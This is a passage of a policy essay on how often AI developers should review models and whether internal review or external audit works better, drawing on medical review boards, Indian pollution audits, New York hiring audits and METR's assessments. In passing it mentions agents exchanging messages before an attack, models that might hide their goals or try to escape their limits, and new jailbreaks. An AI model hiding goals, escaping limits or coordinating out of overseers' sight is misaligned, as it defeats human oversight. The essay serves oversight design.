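This formula leaves out the money each review costs and the time it takes from people who are hard to replace, so by itself it implies that a developer should review its models every day. Suppose Larkfield's biologists need five weeks to run a proper test. On a quarterly schedule they would spend 20 weeks a year testing, and on a monthly schedule they would have to start a new test before finishing the last one. They would probably cope by reusing old questions and spending less time on elicitation, as Anthropic found.

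The formula gives a rough idea of when rushed testing outweighs the benefit of more frequent reviews. With a four-month doubling time, moving from half-yearly to quarterly reviews cuts the growth between reviews from 2.8 times to 1.7 times, a reduction by a factor of about 1.7. If rushed quarterly tests understate the model's ability by more than that factor, careful half-yearly tests would inform the developer better. Nobody knows how large the understatement usually is, so the calculation supports Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't prove that six months was the right choice.

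A bigger problem is that the quantity that doubles may not be the one that matters. Larkfield's model could double its score from 20 correct answers out of 200 to 40 without helping anyone build a weapon, and then a much smaller improvement could supply the one step a novice was missing. The web browser made the model more useful without any increase in training compute. A score can also stop rising while the model keeps improving, because the test has become too easy, as happened with Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge.

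Capability also does not grow smoothly. Developers train and release models in steps, and between steps a finished model changes only as people give it new tools or find better ways to use it. The calculation fits a company's best model at any given time better than any single model. For a single model, the moments just after training and just before a new group gets access matter more than the number of months since the last review.

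A developer can partly avoid the trade-off between frequent and careful reviews by doing both. Microsoft runs a quick assessment during and after training, before release, and at least every six months to catch later improvements. Any model that shows frontier-level capabilities then gets a deeper assessment. The EU Code's lighter tests serve the same purpose, and the developer can trigger them by time, computing power, stage of development or the number of people with access. In the example above, quick monthly tests would keep growth between checks to about 1.2 times. They would still miss any danger they don't measure, so staff need to do the full review at a fixed interval even if every quick test looks fine.

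### What medicine does differently

Medical research has a longer history of scheduled reviews. HHS, the US health department, requires an institutional review board (IRB) to re-review approved research at intervals that suit the degree of risk, and at least once a year. The 2018 version of the rules removed this requirement for many lower-risk studies unless the IRB decides to keep it. According to HHS's *2018 Requirements FAQs*, these include research eligible for expedited review (a quicker procedure for certain kinds of low-risk study) and research whose only remaining work is analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care.

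Most minimal-risk research approved after January 21, 2019, no longer requires yearly review, according to Iowa State University's *Changes to Continuing Review Requirements Summary* (2023). COMIRB's *Changes for Continuing Review* (2018), a notice from a review board at the University of Colorado, excluded research involving the Food and Drug Administration or the departments of defence and veterans' affairs from this change.

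Unexpected problems and proposed changes still trigger a review. Michigan State University notes that investigators must report both, as before, and that an IRB must document why it wants to keep reviewing an exempt study. Previously, yearly review of these low-risk studies was automatic.

Trials of riskier treatments often have a separate monitoring board, which examines the results while the trial is running. In many of these trials, the board meets after a set number of events, such as deaths or heart attacks. If the researchers expect 300 deaths, the board might meet after 100 and again after 200. A board that met on fixed dates might have almost nothing to examine if patients joined slowly, or might meet too late if harm came quickly.

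AI developers could borrow this idea for agents. Calendar time is a poor measure of how much a group of agents has done, because a company can run one agent or a thousand. In a single day, 1,200 agents, about the number that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face attack, could accumulate 28,800 hours of activity, which would take one agent more than three years. A developer could require a review after a set number of agent-hours or monitor alerts. Counting alerts would be closer to a trial board's schedule, but it would work only if the monitors caught most of the bad behaviour.

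The case for dropping yearly review is weaker for AI than for medicine. A low-risk medical study mostly follows a plan the IRB has already approved, and the investigators must ask before changing it. But a chatbot can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing, because users discover new jailbreaks and build better tools around it. Even a stable AI service should therefore have regular reviews, though less often than a new model.

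### When to review the policy

Among companies that state a review interval for their safety policies, most review them about once a year. Amazon, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each promise to do so at least annually. Microsoft discusses every six months how its policy might need to improve. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises a yearly external review and more frequent internal ones. As of December 2025, Meta, xAI and Cohere expected to update their policies but gave no schedule.

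A yearly minimum is useful mainly for companies that would otherwise leave a policy alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently revised theirs more than once a year. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a yearly review may not be enough. Its framework was due for review in April 2026, but in August, when the company needed a standard for safeguards at the Critical threshold, it still hadn't written one.

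A capability trigger would have suited that problem better. When a G42 model reaches one of the company's thresholds, G42 must update its policy to define the next threshold and the stronger safeguards it requires. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to write its Critical standard once a model reached the High threshold, while it still had time. In March 2025 Anthropic made a related promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

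Experts disagree much more about how often to update industry-wide rules. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter suggested regular updates, perhaps every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases, so that developers would know what to expect. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage called for quarterly updates, arguing that a slower process would leave the Code far behind the technology. To help developers plan, he would let them comply with a version up to three months old.

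With a four-month doubling time, capability would grow 64-fold in two years, which seems to favour Brundage's proposal. But the Code asks developers to justify their tests and use up-to-date methods rather than specifying particular tests, and rules like these can last longer than a list of benchmarks. The chairs also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continually between updates, so the choice is partly about whether a change belongs in the Code or in the guidance. Quarterly amendments would give companies and civil society little time to comment on one version before the next. I think a compromise of yearly updates, with guidance in between, would be better than either proposal. California has a yearly cycle for part of its own law. A state department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions, according to an analysis from the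 California Legislature.

### A schedule by maturity stage

Today's review intervals come from experience and judgement. Anthropic's changelog, California's statute and the measures in the EU Code that set its intervals cite no study that compared review intervals for AI. This evidence doesn't show whether quarterly reviews catch more dangers than half-yearly ones.

A developer could compare assessment intervals without putting anyone at risk. Companies often save copies of a model at several points during training. Testers could run the same careful assessment on each copy, find when the model crossed a threshold, and work out how late they would have discovered this on a monthly, quarterly or half-yearly schedule. To measure how much haste weakens an assessment, two teams could test the same model, one with three weeks and the other with eight.

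Until somebody does this, any schedule has to combine existing rules with inference. The one below requires more frequent reviews of models in internal use than of public ones, because staff often work with the newest models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and outsiders can't report problems with models they haven't seen. The intervals are maximums, so an event can always bring a review forward.

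| Maturity stage | Suggested interval | Events that start an earlier review | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One review before the project gets money or computing time | A new purpose, source of data or group of users | Stanford's panel reviews proposals before funding. The events are inference. |
| Prototype | Quick tests every month during training | A fourfold rise in effective compute; first access to tools or the internet; an unexpected jump in a test score | The EU Code requires lighter tests at trigger points, and Anthropic used the fourfold rise. The monthly interval and the other events are inference. |
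| Trained model in internal use | A full review before staff first use it, then every three months | More independence or access; large-scale research without human involvement; an attempt to escape its limits | OpenAI now requires a review before internal use, and California's default for risk summaries is three months. Extending that interval to full reviews is inference. |
| Public release | A full review before release, then every six months | Further training; new tools; more computing power at the time of use; a serious incident or near miss at any developer | The EU Code has a six-month rule for a developer's most capable models and lists similar events. Applying the interval to other new models is inference. |
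| Stable service | A full review every year, with quick tests every three months | Any event listed for public release; a new way around the safeguards; use in a riskier setting | Inference, partly from the lighter rules for low-risk medical studies. No source sets these intervals for a stable AI service. |

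## Internal review and external audit: which works better

How much a review achieves depends a lot on who does it, and even one that happens on schedule can achieve little. Insiders are usually better placed to find a fault early, while outsiders are better placed to report it candidly, but only if the organisation under review can't choose, pay and dismiss them as it likes. The best evidence for this comes from fields other than AI.

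An effective review finds a fault, finds it early, reports it candidly to people who can act on it, and leads the organisation to change what it is doing. Each of these can be checked separately. At Larkfield, where engineers gave a model a web browser and nobody repeated the biology test, a reviewer would have to notice the missing test, ideally before staff started using the browser. She would have to report it to people who could act on it, even if it embarrassed them. Larkfield would then have to run the test or remove the browser.

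Comparing internal review with external audit requires separate measures of detection, speed, candour and change. To measure detection, an organiser can plant known faults in a document and count how many the reviewers notice. Speed is the time between a fault's appearance and its discovery. Candour is harder to measure, but an organiser can compare a reviewer's report with a second, independent measurement of the same thing. Change can be seen in the organisation's later conduct, such as delaying a release.

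Reviewers often notice a problem but find it too late or can't get the organisation to act on it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway. METR found a miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, but only after Anthropic had published the result. Axon's board objected plainly to an armed drone but couldn't stop the company from announcing it. Counting a company's reviews is therefore a poor way to judge how well they work.

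### The case for insiders

Internal reviewers can start sooner than external auditors. They can examine a model while engineers are still training it, read the training records, and ask colleagues about recent changes. External auditors usually need a legal agreement, secure access and a long explanation of how the company's systems fit together before they can begin.

In 2020 Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a procedure for auditing an AI system inside the company that builds it. Auditors first decide what the system is for and which harms to look for. They then map who built each part and whom the system will affect, collect the documents the developers should have produced, and test the system. Finally, they weigh the results against the company's principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which may mean not launching. At Larkfield, the search for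 documents would probably have exposed the problem, because the auditors would have asked for the biology results for the version with the browser and found that there were none.

Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" loosely, to mean any audit a company carries out on itself. Schuett argues for a separate unit that reports to the board. Such a unit would keep directors informed and could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would help employees who fear the managers they want to report.

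Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These results are encouraging, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett found no studies of how well internal audit works at the leading AI developers. He also warns that internal audit adds friction, which matters if speed is the main reason for using insiders.

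Internal review is weakest on candour, because an employee who finds an embarrassing fault has to report it to people who influence her career. Reporting to the board protects her from managers, but directors also want the company to look safe. Internal findings usually stay private, so the public can't tell whether a company has no serious faults or is keeping them quiet. Insiders may also share a mistaken belief, as Anthropic's staff did about the pressure on their models' written reasoning until METR asked about it.

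### The case for outsiders

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies in many industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". It also argues that publishing more information wouldn't be enough, because many details about an AI system are rightly confidential and others mean little to non-experts. The paper proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

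An external auditor has no job at the company to lose and doesn't share its habits of thought. Customers, investors and regulators are also more likely to believe a favourable finding from someone with no stake in it. But external auditors can find only what the company lets them see. An auditor who needs the company's next contract may be less independent than an employee who reports to the board.

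The distinction between internal and external auditors isn't settled. Schuett notes that some researchers classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. By that definition, METR would be an internal auditor of the developers whose models it tests under agreement. The terms of an auditor's work matter more than the label, as an experiment in India shows.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

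In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. To try to keep them honest, the court required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and made a false report grounds for losing the certificate.

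But each factory still chose and paid its own auditor. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of the factories, chosen at random, followed new rules:

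- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

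Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution from the factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a measure of how widely readings typically spread around their average). The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

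Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This makes it hard to argue that choosing an auditor carefully is enough.

#### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still win more business if assignment weren't random. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the bonuses for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

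The new rules didn't get more factories to submit an audit. In both groups, roughly a quarter to a third submitted none in a given year. Some said the requirement didn't apply to them. Better incentives can make an audit more honest, but only if the audit takes place.

The experiment compared two forms of external audit, so it doesn't show that either is better than internal review. Chimney emissions are also easier to check than AI models, because a second team can measure the same smoke and expect a similar number, while two expert teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model could hide its goals. Repeating checks would suit narrower claims. For example, an outside team could rerun one in five of a developer's tests on a saved copy of the model and compare the scores.

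Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms. Few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and only about a dozen companies have published safety policies. A central fund would be easier to copy. Every large developer could pay into it, and someone other than the developers could choose the auditor.

### New York City's hiring audits

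New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. Employers must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias by sex and race every year, and they must publish a summary and tell applicants that they use the tool. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the auditor reports a ratio of 0.8 for women. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

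Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

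These figures don't prove that most employers are breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and disagree about whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* is named for the result, which is that an outsider can't tell why an employer has published nothing. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have an audit that it prefers to hide.

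Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. This may help explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the ratios in the reports that *Null Compliance* examined were above 0.8. Readers can't tell how much of this is due to fair tools rather than employers' choices about what to publish.

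The audits are often weak. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data on applicants' sex and race, results pooled in ways that readers couldn't follow, and questionable uses of test data. Some tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could have failed it once the researchers considered the applicants with missing data. Some employers and auditors also post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the record of earlier results. Most employers that use these tools lease them, so they and their auditors typically don't see the underlying system or its training data.

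#### Two reviews of the same audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

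Two reviewers rarely examine the same material separately and make both sets of findings public. The difference between these findings is large, but the comptroller's staff were looking for the department's mistakes, and the problems they found were potential ones, not proven violations. Independence may not have been the main reason for the difference. The department hadn't used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so a more careful review by its own staff might have found many of the problems. The department has since agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

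The department mostly waited for complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about a tool they didn't know an employer was using. A law on AI audits would work better if a regulator decided which companies had to comply, kept every audit report in one place, and had staff able to judge the reports.

### Decades of IRBs, and no measure of success

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that neither of the two agencies overseeing institutional review boards (IRBs) had assessed how well the boards protect the people in studies. IRBs ought to offer the best evidence on whether ethics review works, since US law has required them for some research since 1974.

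The agencies inspect some boards. From 2010, the health department's research protection office averaged seven inspections a year, covering fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees. The Food and Drug Administration averaged 133. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, but a board could follow them all and still overlook a dangerous study. GAO also cites four systematic reviews of the research, which found no validated measure of how well boards protect people. Official bodies had been calling for one since 1998.

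It is hard to measure how well an institutional review board (IRB) works because it is only one of several protections. Sponsors, universities and investigators also try to prevent harm, so when a study ends safely, nobody can tell how much the board contributed. AI companies face the same difficulty. A year without a catastrophe may be due to good reviews, other safeguards or models that weren't dangerous to begin with.

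GAO's investigators tested boards more directly by inventing a medical device, writing a study plan for it and seeking approval from three independent IRBs, which have no ties to the institutions that conduct or sponsor research. In 2009 GAO reported that one of the three had approved the plan. That board later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often IRBs make such mistakes, but the method shows whether reviewers notice a fault the testers already know about.

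The result is also a reason not to assume that outsiders are stricter. Independent review boards handled 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that these boards may put revenue ahead of protecting participants because they earn more by reviewing more studies. University boards also have a conflict of interest, because their institutions want research money. The country has about 2,300 boards, enough for researchers to have compared the two kinds long ago, but nobody can say which does better because there is no accepted measure of how well they protect participants.

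GAO recommended that the agencies work with researchers, participants and others to find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. The options included sending boards mock study plans, having other experts audit their meetings, and surveying people who take part in research. The health department agreed with the recommendation. AI developers could most easily adopt the practice of sending mock plans.

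### METR's access to four AI developers

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes unusually deep access. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning the models wrote before answering. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

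METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies could decide which of their confidential information appeared in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing. The assessment also covered each company's use of AI rather than a single product, so METR didn't have to wait for a release.

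The terms still gave the companies a good deal of control. Any company could leave before approving the use of its confidential information, and METR wouldn't tell the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. This resembles the problem in New York, where the companies with the most to hide are the easiest to overlook.

Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details. METR promised to mention this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that no redaction was important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but that some interesting supporting details were removed. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft for information and made minor edits after their comments.

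METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with AI companies to do its work, and that this affected the design of the assessment and some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to the main question. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. A careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway, but comparisons are one of the most useful things an outsider can offer, because a company's own staff can't see inside its rivals.

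METR stood by its conclusions, and there is no sign that any company changed them. But its account suggests that an auditor can feel pressure even when the client doesn't dictate the findings. A company that disliked the report could decline to take part in the next one, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

### Who picks, pays and can dismiss the auditor

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? |
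|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The factory, by choosing somebody else |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The factory can't |
| New York City | The employer | Usually the employer | The employer, by choosing somebody else for the next yearly audit |
| METR's assessment | Each company agreed to work with METR | METR's summary mentions no fee | Each company, without a public explanation |
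| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Probably the company, under standard terms that limit shopping around | Probably the company at first, while others explore alternatives | An oversight body could also remove an auditor's accreditation |

Only the Gujarat experiment took all three powers away from the audited organisation. It did so with the regulator's backing, which no AI auditor has had on the same scale.

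#### A scale for how much to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use four AI Assurance Levels to state how much confidence their findings deserve. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it for advanced AI in general, but they want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the company more fully.

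At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues concede that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, and METR had acknowledged a similar limit in its first review of an Anthropic report. Publishing the level would at least let readers see how much of an auditor's conclusion rests on trust.

Under the proposal, auditors would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. If an auditor had approved Larkfield's model on the assumption that it had no internet access, the approval would have ended when engineers connected the browser. Somebody would still have to notice the change, so Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring.

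To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body would accredit auditors and discipline bad ones, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

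Accreditation is worth having, but it wasn't enough in Gujarat, where auditors already needed a certificate and could lose it for lying. False reports were still common until somebody repeated the measurements and changed who paid the auditors. Audit schemes should therefore introduce alternative payment early. Some of the people who wrote the 2026 proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI, which would gain business or influence if audits became routine. This gives them an interest in the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

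#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This could combine the speed of internal review with the independence of external audit. An evaluator working at OpenAI when staff first noticed agents exchanging messages could have asked about it that week instead of waiting for a written report.

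Embedded evaluators risk gradually becoming insiders. After months of working beside the same engineers, they may adopt the engineers' assumptions or hesitate to criticise people they like. They also depend on the company for access to its offices and computers. The pledges are voluntary, so a company could withdraw them, much as Google and DeepMind closed their outside boards.

An outside body could reduce these risks by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and moving them between companies every year or two. The company would need a way to remove an evaluator who leaked secrets, but it should have to give its reasons to that body and announce the departure. Evaluators are in a much stronger position to raise awkward findings if their removal would make news. METR's silent exit clause instead allows departures to go unannounced.

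#### Yearly audits by law

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 would require yearly audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge, and it would apply to developers that would never volunteer for an audit. But New York's experience suggests that the value of such a duty will depend on easily neglected details, such as who decides whether a developer is covered and whether the state has experts to read the reports.

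If developers hire their own auditors, Illinois will have much the same arrangement as Gujarat had before the experiment. The state could improve on this without choosing every auditor, by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of the audit work. Yearly audits would also be too slow to catch a problem like Larkfield's, which lasted eight months. They are better suited to checking whether a company carries out its own faster reviews and acts on them.

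### Why nobody has run a controlled comparison for AI

Nobody has randomly assigned some AI developers to internal review and others to external audit. Developers choose whether to allow external audits, and those with better practices may be more willing to do so, so if audited companies had fewer incidents, the audits might not be the reason. Most large developers also use both kinds of review, and the reviewers can influence each other, as in METR's first review for Anthropic.

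There are also too few companies. Suppose 10% of developers without an external audit have a serious incident in a given year, and audits would cut that to 5%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group would need roughly this many company-years of data:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

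Here *p*₁ is 0.10 and *p*₂ is 0.05, so *n* is about 430 company-years per group. With twelve developers split evenly, each group would supply six company-years of data a year, and the experiment would take about 72 years. Catastrophes should be much rarer than this, so an experiment that counted them would take even longer. The models and review methods would also change greatly in the meantime.

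Researchers could learn faster by measuring how well reviewers find and report faults. The literature offers little help so far. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* leaves to future research how internal audit, external evaluations, safety teams and boards should divide the work.

A developer could plant ten faults in an old risk report, such as a miscounted survey answer, a missing test and an update that nobody assessed. An internal team and an outside team would then review the report separately, with the same records and the same deadline. A second outside team would receive only the report, to show how much access to the records matters. The organisers would record how many faults each team found and how long it took, then repeat the exercise with other reports, because one good reviewer could skew the result of a single trial.

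Like GAO's fictitious device, the planted faults would provide a known right answer. The faults would have to resemble real ones, and the organisers should mix the test in with ordinary work because reviewers might try harder if they knew about it. To measure candour, the organisers could plant some faults that would embarrass senior managers and compare each team's private notes with its final report.
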